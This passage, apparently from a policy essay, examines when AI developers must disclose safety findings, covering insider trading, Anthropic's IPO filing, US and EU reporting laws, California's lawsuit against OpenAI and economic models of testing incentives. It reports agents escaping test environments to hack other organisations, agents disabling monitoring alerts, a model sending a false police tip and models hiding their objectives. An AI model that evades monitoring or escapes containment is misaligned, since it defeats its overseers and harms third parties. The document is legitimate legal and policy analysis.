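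Contracts like this also let employees profit from findings that barely affect the company's value. In the payment example, the finding takes $4 billion off the value of a $40 billion developer. If the company were worth $1.1 trillion, the same loss would be only 0.4%. An employee could hardly profit from that by selling shares, and the finding might not count as material. But a contract on the right narrow question could still pay five times its price.

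Employers differ in which bets they forbid. OpenAI bars only bets in which inside knowledge gives an unfair advantage, while the gun maker Smith & Wesson bars any position connected to the company, according to Intelligize. Apple restricted its staff's use of prediction markets in a filing reported by AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026). At least half of the largest US banks also limit such bets, according to Haque's *Could a prediction market bet get you fired by your bank?* (2026). A total ban on bets about the employer is easier to enforce than a test of unfairness, because an investigator only has to show that the employee placed the bet. An AI developer's ban would also need to cover bets about competitors and about companies that its models could affect.

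### What changed when Anthropic went public

Before November 2026, Anthropic's staff could sell shares only through occasional arrangements that the company controlled, such as the sale planned that February. Fraud law applied to those sales too. The shares now trade daily, so employees have many more chances to sell before bad news.

Anthropic sold most of the 980 million shares in the offering, at $83 each, and existing holders sold about 23.6 million (Anthropic, 2026). Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports that the seven founders sold equal amounts, which account for all of the existing holders' sales. The price was set before trading began on November 19, so the founders couldn't react to the market. They would have received more at the opening price of $111.50 and slightly less at the November 24 close of $81.91. The shares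 later rose after the cryptography findings, so there is no sign that the founders sold ahead of bad news.

As early as the first day of trading, nonfounder directors and officers, employees, former employees and consultants could together sell up to 315 million shares, worth about $26 billion at the offer price. The filing capped these sales at 10% of the group's restricted holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists when more shares become available.

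| Date | Shares that holders may begin to sell |
|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | 315 million |
| December 15, 2026 | 303 million |
| January 5, 2027 | 303 million |
| January 19, 2027 | 353 million |
| February 2, 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the annual results | 1.7 billion |

These dates spread out the sales, but they also let everyone at the company know in advance when a high price would be most welcome. A 1% fall just before December 15 would cost holders about $250 million if they all sold at around $83. Edmans and colleagues' results suggest watching for good news before such dates and bad news after them. A single instance of either pattern would prove nothing, since a developer that publishes often will always have some news near a sale date.

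Before its listing, Anthropic considered requiring all employees to sell their shares through preset plans, according to The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO The Information reports*. Under these plans, known as 10b5-1 plans, employees set the terms of future sales while they have no inside information. Ordinary staff must then wait at least 30 days before the first sale, and directors and officers at least 90. Only 13% of the large US companies in the S&P 100 require or encourage even their directors and executives to trade solely through such plans, according to 董's Chinese-language account, *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例*.

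董 reports that one reason for the idea of preset sales was to let information keep flowing freely among Anthropic's staff. Haft had a similar concern. A company can prevent insider trading by telling fewer people about its findings, but then a security engineer may never hear about odd behaviour that an alignment researcher noticed. Preset sales let more people know about a finding without letting them choose when to sell.

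Preset plans can still leave employees with a reason to delay disclosure, though. Suppose an employee's plan sells 1,000 shares on February 2, and she confirms a serious flaw on January 25. She can't change the sale date, but she might be able to delay publication. If publication would cut the share price by $8, holding it until February 3 would save her $8,000. A senior executive selling a million shares would save $8 million. Preset plans therefore work best when the people with upcoming sales don't control the publication date. Intelligize points out that these plans also don't address event contracts.

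Now that Anthropic is listed, its directors and senior officers must publicly report most of their trades within two business days. Outsiders can therefore compare these insiders' sales with the dates when the company learned of a finding, provided the company publishes those dates. The law also forbids the directors and officers to short the company's shares. Neither rule applies to the ordinary researchers who see test results first.

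## When must a developer report a finding to investors or governments?

The disclose-or-abstain rule bars insiders from trading on an undisclosed finding, but a company that doesn't trade can stay silent unless another law requires it to speak. Securities law protects people who buy shares. Newer AI laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers to report some dangers to a government.

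### Silence, half-truths and lies

US securities law has no general rule requiring companies to publish everything investors would want to know. Its main fraud provision for company statements, the SEC's Rule 10b-5(b), forbids false statements about material facts. It also forbids half-truths, statements that mislead because they leave something out.

The Supreme Court ruled on a company's failure to disclose a risk in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored oil, including a high-sulphur fuel used by ships. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a limit on sulphur in shipping fuel, to take effect in 2020, and Macquarie's filings didn't discuss it. When the company announced in February 2018 that customers were renting less storage, its shares fell about 41%. Moab, an investor, sued, arguing that SEC rules required Macquarie to discuss known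 trends that threatened its business.

The Court ruled unanimously that a company that breaks such a requirement by staying silent commits fraud under Rule 10b-5(b) only if its silence makes something else it said misleading. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

In the payment example, the developer sells a 5% stake in week eight, and the buyers overpay by $200 million. The buyers would have no claim under this clause if the developer said nothing about what its model can do to payment systems, but they would probably have one if it told them that it tests for dangerous hacking abilities and restricts any model that has them. Investors putting in $2 billion usually ask questions and demand written answers, so the developer would find it difficult to stay silent.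 Someone who buys a few shares from an employee has much less chance to ask.

The ruling also leaves the SEC free to penalise a company that omits what its rules require.

A company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has already happened. In March 2018 Google discovered a bug in its social network, Google+, that had exposed private data from up to 500,000 accounts. An internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators, and Google kept quiet until the *Wall Street Journal* reported the bug in October. Meanwhile its parent company, Alphabet, twice told investors that its list of risks, which described security failures as something that could happen, had not materially changed. A federal appeals court allowed investors to sue in 2021, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

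Google said it had found no evidence that anyone misused the data. The case is therefore a useful precedent for a safety finding that has harmed nobody, although the settlement doesn't establish that Alphabet broke the law.

### What must a prospectus contain?

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public files a registration statement with the SEC, usually on Form S-1. Most of it is the prospectus that investors receive. The statement must include audited accounts, a description of the business, important lawsuits, trends likely to affect results, and the main risks of buying the shares.

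Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy a company's shares can sue it if the registration statement omits a material fact that the rules required. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Suppose a developer sells ten million shares at $83 and the price falls to $75 when an omitted finding comes out. The buyers could claim up to $80 million, less any part of the fall that the company can show had another cause.

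A developer's duty to tell investors about a finding depends on whether it matters to them as investors. Publishing the payment flaw would cut the value of a $40 billion developer by 10%, or $4 billion, which is almost certainly material. A $1.1 trillion company might reasonably leave out a $4 billion loss, although the shops would be in just as much danger. A larger developer can therefore have a weaker duty to tell investors about the same threat to the public.

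### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of its S-1. It filed the S-1 publicly on October 26, a little over three weeks before its shares began trading. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages cover threats to the business.

Anthropic's most unusual warning is that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern the company says some of its staff share. The passages about how the company works are more useful to investors. Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. If Claude misbehaved, it could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into later models. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting around some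 safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result".

That last admission resembles a safety finding because it describes something the company has seen. The warnings about harmful actions are mostly hypothetical. In the passages Nolan quotes, criminals "have already" used AI in major cyberattacks, while autonomous systems "could" do harm without human intervention. But by October, Anthropic had published several cases in which Claude got into other organisations' systems. A hypothetical warning is less likely to mislead when the actual cases are public. The Google+ bug, by contrast, was not public.

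Anthropic also disclosed in the filing that it postponed the first stage of training a new model by more than a month while it strengthened protections against theft of the model, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The company warned that such measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue.

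Anthropic's reputation for caution is a commercial asset, and the company lists damage to it as a risk in its prospectus. Nolan includes the reputation of chief executive Dario Amodei among the five warnings that stood out. The company also warns that its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude could cause "significant reputational harm" whoever wins, and could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. Anthropic further warns that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". This legal risk follows from the law on half-truths, under which a developer that promises nothing about safety has fewer statements to defend.

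Readers disagree about how frank the document is. Nolan calls it perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures from any company trying to go public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, to make Anthropic sound like a normal business. Both could be right, because the warnings are extraordinary for a prospectus but mild next to Amodei's own estimate, which Nolan reports, of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. An investor who read only that AI "could pose" such a risk would be unlikely to guess a figure that high.

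*Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) argues that the filing describes how AI could harm shareholders but leaves out how Anthropic's products could harm everyone else. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh the public's interests alongside shareholders'. Delaware, where it is registered, requires it to issue a periodic statement on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti wants it to publish a "Public Risk Statement" as well, covering, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

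The complaint about audience is fair, since securities law does work that way. But Chakravorti's proposed remedy would do less to reveal hidden findings. It would draw on a register of 103 AI risks compiled from investigations, court cases, media and technical reports, so most of its contents are already known. A public risk statement would reveal new safety findings only if the company had to include its unpublished results.

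Section 11 also lets only buyers sue, although withholding good news hurts people who sell before the news comes out. Anthropic shared its draft lattice results with outside cryptographers on November 16, three days before trading began at an offer price of $83. Even if those results were material and missing from the prospectus, buyers would have little to sue over, because the shares rose when the news came out.

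### Four business days for a cyberattack

Listed companies must report some events between their regular filings. Since December 2023, an SEC rule has required most US public companies to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days. The report must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business. The US Attorney General can allow a delay if publication would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

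The four days begin when the company decides that the incident is material. It must decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident, but an investigation can take weeks. If staff discover a break-in on March 1 and the company decides on Monday, March 22, that it is material, the report is due on March 26.

The rule covers unauthorised events that endanger the company's own systems or the information on them. If agents break into their developer's research machines, the developer might have to report it if the damage is material. If agents escape and break into another company's systems, the event fits the definition much less well for the developer, although the victim may have to report it if it is a listed company. The rule does not cover a test showing that a model could break into payment software, because no break-in has occurred.

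### Three AI laws

The AI laws don't depend on share prices. California's came first and took effect in January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", which can take any of these forms:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and this results in death or injury
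- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must happen in particular ways, such as through expert help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage.

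New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's four kinds of incident almost word for word but gives developers less time to report them.

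The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes its strictest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. These providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which describes the duties in more detail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

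| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | One of the four critical safety incidents | Same four incidents | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights; under the code, a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having facts that support a reasonable belief, that an incident happened | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
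| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | New office in the Department of Financial Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What stays confidential | The report, which is exempt from public records law; anonymised yearly summaries begin in 2027 | The report, with the same exemption; yearly summaries begin in 2028 | Trade secrets and other confidential information that officials receive |
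| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American penalties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. In California and New York, only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties.

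The event that triggers a report matters more than the deadline for filing it. If someone steals a model's weights, neither American law requires an incident report until the theft leads to death, injury or a catastrophe. By then, it is too late for an early warning to help the public. The European code treats the theft itself as a serious cybersecurity breach and requires a report within five days.

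### Does any of this cover the payment flaw?

Suppose the developer in the payment example earned $520 million last year, or $10 million a week, which makes it a large frontier developer. Its staff confirm in week one that the model can exploit the payment software, and no thief has yet used it.

| Duty | Does the finding trigger it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5(b), when selling shares privately | No | The developer may keep silent if it doesn't mislead the buyers |
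| Prospectus, if it sells shares to the public | Probably | The finding would cut its value by 10% |
| Four-day cybersecurity report, if it is listed | No | Nobody has broken into its systems |
| California and New York incident reports | No | There has been no harm, loss of control or deception |
| California and New York transparency reports | Not yet | The next one is due with a new or substantially modified model |
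| California and New York summaries of risk from internal use | Probably not | The danger comes from customers' use |
| EU serious incident report | No | There has been no serious incident |
| Updated safety report under the EU code | Probably | The finding may undermine the developer's case that the model is safe enough to sell |

In this example, the American incident rules are not triggered (see the first row of the earlier table), so their deadlines never start and officials receive no report to keep confidential. The developer faces no penalty for silence alone. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* makes the same point about even graver findings. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require the company to report that danger to the Office of Emergency Services.

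The transparency report is the closest American law comes to requiring developers to disclose test results. Both states require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, by the time they release a new model. If the developer had found the flaw before release, it might have had to include it. But the flaw may not be serious enough to count as a catastrophic risk. To steal more than $1 billion from 100,000 shops in one incident, a thief would have to take an average of more than $10,000 from each, and a human directing the attack might count as meaningful supervision.

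Even when the duty applies, developers have a lot of freedom over what they write. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. Developers can also redact trade secrets and material whose disclosure would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

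A large developer can create a stricter duty for itself, because both states penalise large developers that break their own published safety frameworks. If a framework promised to warn the makers of vulnerable software within a week, failing to warn them by then would be a violation. A developer could avoid this duty by leaving the promise out of its framework.

The European code is the only AI rule likely to apply to this finding in the first week. Signatories give the AI Office a report on each model explaining why its systemic risks are acceptable, and large-scale cyberattacks are among the risks they must assess. If they later have reason to think the explanation no longer holds, they must update the report. The AI Office would then learn about the payment flaw, but the shops might not.

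If thieves used the model in week five to steal $40 million, neither American law would clearly require an incident report, since the loss is far below $1 billion and nobody was hurt. The European code would require the developer to report within five days of learning that its model was involved if the theft was a serious cybersecurity breach, or within 15 days if it was only serious harm to property. The report would go to the AI Office, which would have to protect the developer's confidential information. Missing the deadline could bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of annual revenue, whichever is higher. For this developer the limit would be €15 million, because 3% of its $520 million revenue is $15.6 million, which is worth less than €15 million.

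None of these incident rules requires the developer to warn the payment-software maker, the company that can repair the flaw. Whether the maker finds out depends on the developer's own policy or on an official passing the information along.

### When does the deadline start?

The law California enacted gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so slower monitoring means a later deadline. The Assembly's analysis described a stricter deadline of 15 days from the incident itself, which a developer that took three weeks to notice the incident would already have missed.

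New York's 72-hour reporting period can start as soon as a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident happened, even if it hasn't decided that one did. Managers therefore can't delay the deadline by declining to reach a conclusion, though they can still fail to collect the facts.

For example, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20, 2026. If their behaviour had been reportable under all three systems, and New York's law had already been in force, the deadlines for reporting it, counted from that day, would have been July 23 in New York, July 25 under the European code and August 4 in California. OpenAI told the public on July 21, so none of these deadlines would have made much difference.

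If the clock had started on July 5, when the company opened a security incident, New York's deadline would have been July 8, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began. California's would have been July 20, a week after the attack ended. That start date is a stretch, because the company didn't yet understand what it was dealing with. But the example shows that a reporting law can prevent harm only if the developer recognises the early signs and the law covers them before anyone is hurt.

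It's debatable whether the break-in met California's definition. It killed nobody and didn't cause $1 billion in damage, so it could qualify only under the category for deceptive models. The agents had got around their controls during a test of hacking skill. A lawyer for the state could argue that the test wasn't designed to make the agents deceive their developer, while OpenAI could argue that getting out of a test environment isn't deceiving the company.

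### California sues OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and the company's safety practices. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) names two laws, both much older than SB 53. The state's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other law lets officials act against a public nuisance, which is something that interferes with rights a whole community shares.

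These laws apply even if no one has died, and they have no $1 billion threshold. The state argues that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control and constant supervision, while knowing that the models behaved unpredictably and that its safeguards were inadequate. Like a half-truth claim in securities law, this claim is about misleading statements, but the state brings it on behalf of customers and the public.

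The complaint contains one of the few figures on unpublished incidents at any developer. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these cases. If both numbers are right, OpenAI had disclosed roughly a third of the cases.

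This is stronger evidence of withholding than a late system card, because the larger number came from the company. It still doesn't show why the company didn't publish the other cases. Some may have been trivial and others under investigation. The count also depends on what OpenAI and the state each mean by losing control, which a court may have to settle.

The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its inquiry. Bonta's office served a subpoena on September 30 and sued 47 days later. According to the office, the company had replied with some public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and had refused to give details of every incident it knew about. If true, this matters beyond the present case, because a regulator needs to know which incidents occurred to determine which ones a company should have reported.

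OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seems to single out the company over a problem every major lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards, and its framework for identifying agents that depart from instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI did publish those reports, which makes it harder to call the company secretive, but they don't resolve the question about the other 50 or so incidents.

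Boone reports that Bonta also cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This is close to SB 53's fourth category, and OpenAI would have to report it if the agents had used deception and the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI would be the first to judge whether the risk was materially greater. A report to the Office of Emergency Services would be confidential, so the public couldn't tell whether OpenAI had made one.

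The state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, take any profits from the alleged violations and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation on each of the two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total at most $400,000. Courts can also count each misleading statement as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each misleading communication in its marketing of surgical mesh. If a court counted OpenAI's assurances about safety this way, the penalties could be far larger than those for the incidents.

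### Inquiries in Washington and Brussels

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also using a law against deception. In mid-October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

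The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices in almost any industry. An FTC inquiry can uncover documents, but it isn't a finding of wrongdoing. It may also take years, so customers can't rely on it for a timely warning.

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on December 4. Both had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, so the investigations would be an early indication of how it intends to use that power.

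The companies may have a defence. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) mentions lawyers who argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. The exemption applies to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. It doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions, but the agents were supposed to be in isolated environments, so a company could say it never intended a real-world test.

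The opposing argument is that the exemption can't remove every duty during development. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use, and the word "development" would have no purpose if no duties applied during that stage. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. A company could reply that the duties begin only when the model goes on sale, and then cover risks left over from development.

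Whether a model has been released may therefore matter. OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on experimental models, so the company has a fairly strong claim to the exemption. Claude Haiku 4.5 was already on the market when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, so Anthropic could hardly say it was still awaiting release. The distinction makes no difference to the people who receive a false tip or own a damaged server.

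California and New York have avoided most of this dispute. Their definitions of catastrophic risk cover the development and storage of a model, and their incident forms include a question about whether an event involved internal use of a model. New York exempts academic research at accredited universities but has no similar exemption for companies. A developer in either state couldn't avoid reporting by saying that the model was still in the laboratory, but it could still argue that no report was required because nobody had been hurt.

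## Would a duty to disclose make developers test less?

A strict duty to disclose could lead developers to run fewer tests, because they can report only what they have found. A developer that never tries its model on payment software, for example, has no finding about that use to report. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly for ordinary products.

### A test that nobody runs

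Suppose a company is about to sell a product that is equally likely to be worth 100 or 20 to buyers. Neither the company nor the buyers know which, but a test costing 10 would reveal which. Buyers pay what the product is worth on average given what they know, and they can't see whether the company has run the test.

If the law makes the company publish any result it gets, and the company obeys, silence means it hasn't tested. An untested product sells for 60, the average of 100 and 20. A tested product sells for 100 half the time and 20 the other half, which also averages 60, but the test costs 10. Testing would leave the company with 50 on average, so it doesn't test.

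If disclosure is voluntary, buyers may suspect that a silent company tested its product and hid a bad result. Buyers who expect the company to test will pay only 20 when it says nothing. The company then earns an average of 50 by testing, after paying for the test, and 20 by not testing, so it tests. It would also test if buyers were more trusting and paid 60 for a silent company's product. It could then publish a result of 100 and hide a result of 20, earning 80 on average, or 70 after paying for the test, compared with 60 if it didn't test.

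Matthews and Postlewaite studied an early model of this choice in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1984). They assumed that testing was free, as Bar-Gill and Porat point out in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (2017). In the example, a company under compulsory disclosure would be indifferent between running a free test and not testing, and any small cost would deter it from testing.

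Less testing isn't necessarily bad. The test in the example changes only the price, so the 10 spent on it is wasted, and a duty to disclose would avoid that waste. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) concluded that voluntary disclosure makes people gather too much information and that it is desirable to require sellers to disclose. Buyers may need the freedom to keep quiet, as Kronman argued, but a developer selling access to a model is a seller.

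Buyers' expectations matter more when the test is expensive. If the test costs 30, a company whose buyers expect it to test gets 30 by testing and 20 by staying silent, so it tests. If buyers don't expect a test, the company gets 50 by testing and 60 by not testing. A developer with a reputation for careful testing may therefore have to keep testing, while buyers don't penalize a less careful competitor for not doing so.

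### When buyers can't tell who has tested

In that example, buyers know what a company's silence means. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) assume that the cost of testing varies between companies and that buyers can't see it. Suppose 50 of 100 companies can test for 10, and the other 50 for 70. Under voluntary disclosure, only the first 50 test. Half of them find that their product is good and say so. The other 25 find that theirs is bad and keep quiet, as do the 50 companies that never tested. These 75 companies' products are worth about 47 on average, so buyers overpay by 27 for the bad ones and underpay by 13 for the untested ones.

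A duty to disclose removes both errors, but it also leads companies to run fewer tests. Even a test that helps consumers may lose the company money, because the company collects only part of the benefit. Polinsky and Shavell calculate that a company under compulsory disclosure collects exactly half of the benefit when demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. A test worth $12 million to society is then worth $6 million to the company, which won't run it if it costs $8 million.

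Voluntary disclosure makes testing more profitable, so some good results reach customers who otherwise wouldn't have bought the product. Either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better overall, and Polinsky and Shavell couldn't find a simple condition that determines which. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) gives the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish them all.

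### When a warning prevents harm

So far the finding has mattered only to buyers deciding what to pay. Now suppose the product worth 20 also has a flaw that will cost other people 50 unless someone warns them. The expected harm is 25, so a test costing 10 is well worth running if the result becomes public.

| Rule | Does the company test? | Cost of testing | Expected harm to others | Total loss |
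|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | Yes | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| Duty to disclose only | No | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Duty to test only | Yes | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| Duty to test and disclose | Yes | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Voluntary disclosure works badly here because the company publishes the good result, which prevents no harm, and withholds the bad one. Buyers may guess from its silence that something is wrong, but they don't know what to repair. Bar-Gill and Porat reach the same conclusion about a homeowner who can hire a surveyor to look for underground water. If only bad news would lead anyone to do something useful, the survey is wasted under voluntary disclosure. They make an exception for cases where people can act on suspicion alone, as when a buyer treats a whole house for termites without knowing whether it has any. A shop could also drop its payment software on suspicion, but it would be very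 expensive for 100,000 shops to do so.

The law needs to require testing as well as disclosure when a test costs less than the harm it would prevent but more than the company would gain from it. In the example, the company gains nothing by sparing other people. If it had to compensate them for more than 40% of the harm, a duty to disclose would be enough, because the test costs 10 and would prevent 25 in harm. Polinsky and Shavell find that if companies have to pay for all the harm their products do to customers, the choice of disclosure rule makes no difference. But a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

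The company may also want to test because it can fix the flaws it finds. If spending 30 on repairs would raise a product's value from 20 to 100, testing earns the company 75 on average after all costs, compared with 60 for an untested product. A duty to disclose therefore discourages testing most when the likely flaws are hard to fix.

Developers usually have some idea of what a test will show, and this makes the problem worse. Suppose half of them privately think their product has an 80% chance of being good, and the other half think 20%. Under a duty to disclose, the confident developers test and get 74 on average. Once buyers realise this, they pay 36 for an untested product. A worried developer would get only 26 on average by testing, so it doesn't test, even though its test would prevent 40 of expected harm and a confident developer's would prevent only 10. In Bar-Gill and Porat's model,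 too, the wrong sellers investigate.

One proposed compromise lets a seller keep quiet until the contract is signed, but then requires the seller to tell the buyer everything. The seller has a stronger reason to test than under an ordinary duty to disclose, and the buyer may overpay but still learns of the flaw in time to repair it. This works for a house, which the owner sells once. A developer sells access to its model every week, so there is no obvious moment when the sale is over. The compromise also does nothing for people who never buy from the developer.

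Heavier penalties for withholding information can also reduce disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who pays damages to buyers if caught withholding information. In the model, raising the damages or the chance of getting caught makes sellers disclose less often. Buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a silent seller's product, which makes silence more attractive. A fine paid to the government wouldn't have this effect, because buyers wouldn't receive the money.

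### Chemicals: a duty to report but not to test

US chemical law comes close to the table's second row. Since 1976, the Toxic Substances Control Act has required a company to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical poses a substantial risk. For decades the law generally didn't require companies to look for such information. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2005 that companies didn't have to test a new chemical before the EPA reviewed it unless a specific EPA rule required testing, and that they generally didn't test voluntarily.

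The theory predicts that a duty to disclose would lead a company to skip the tests, but a company that wanted to save money would have skipped them even without that duty.

In 2016 Congress made it easier for the EPA to order tests, but the agency still needs time to review the results. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), it is falling further behind its legal deadlines and probably won't order more tests until it has reviewed studies due in 2027.

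Many companies that did test kept the results to themselves. In EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991), the agency complained that some were weighing up the evidence and wrongly discounting serious effects such as tumours in animals. It also rejected the excuse that a chemical was still in development and nobody had been exposed to it. (An AI developer could easily say the same of a dangerous ability in an unreleased model.)

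In the notice, the EPA offered companies an amnesty. Those that signed up by May 2, 1991 would search their files and hand over overdue studies, paying a penalty of $15,000 for each study that involved effects in humans and $6,000 for each of the others, up to $1 million per company. The ordinary penalty was up to $25,000 a day, so a single study two years late could in theory have cost a company about $18 million. Companies that signed up had some reason to be thorough, because they could still face ordinary penalties for anything they wrongly left out. The EPA also warned that it would pursue companies that did not sign up.

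*Toxic Deception*, a 1996 book by the journalists Dan Fagin and Marianne Lavelle, reports that companies handed in more than 10,000 studies. So the duty to report had clearly not stopped them from testing, though nobody can count the tests they decided not to run. It hadn't made them report these studies either, and fear of penalties for lateness seems to have been part of the reason. The total probably overstates how many important findings they had hidden, because a company reached the penalty cap after about 167 animal studies and could then hand in every other doubtful one for free.

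A later EPA programme had a clearer measure of success. EPA's *EPCRA Enforcement Results* describes a drive to get factories to report nitrate compounds. Nearly 600 companies agreed to audit more than 1,000 sites and paid about $1.4 million, or roughly $2,300 per company. The reporting rate rose from 60% to 98%. The EPA could calculate that rate because it knew fairly well who should be reporting. No regulator has a comparable list of AI developers with unpublished safety findings.

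The chemical company DuPont missed the chance the amnesty offered. It used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. The EPA later alleged that DuPont had known since 1981 that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus, and that it had failed to report either this or the chemical's presence in public drinking water. The agency received the 1981 result only in 2001, from a lawyer representing local people. In 2005, without admitting it had broken the law, DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. This was then the EPA's largest civil administrative penalty, but Nathaniel Rich wrote in the *New York Times Magazine* that it came to less than 2% of DuPont's profits from PFOA that year.

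Ten years after the blood test, DuPont could probably have reported the result under the EPA's amnesty for a $15,000 penalty. But the amnesty covered only penalties for late reporting, not claims by people who had drunk the water. In 2017, DuPont and a company it had spun off settled about 3,500 of those claims for $671 million. Lowering the penalty for late reporting is unlikely to make a company disclose a finding when most of the potential cost comes from other liabilities. An amnesty can also encourage companies to wait for the next one, which may be why the EPA described this one as a one-time offer.

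### Medicines: a duty to test but not to publish

Drug companies must run trials before they can sell a new medicine, so regulators worry less about whether they will test at all. But for a long time, companies could choose which results to publish.

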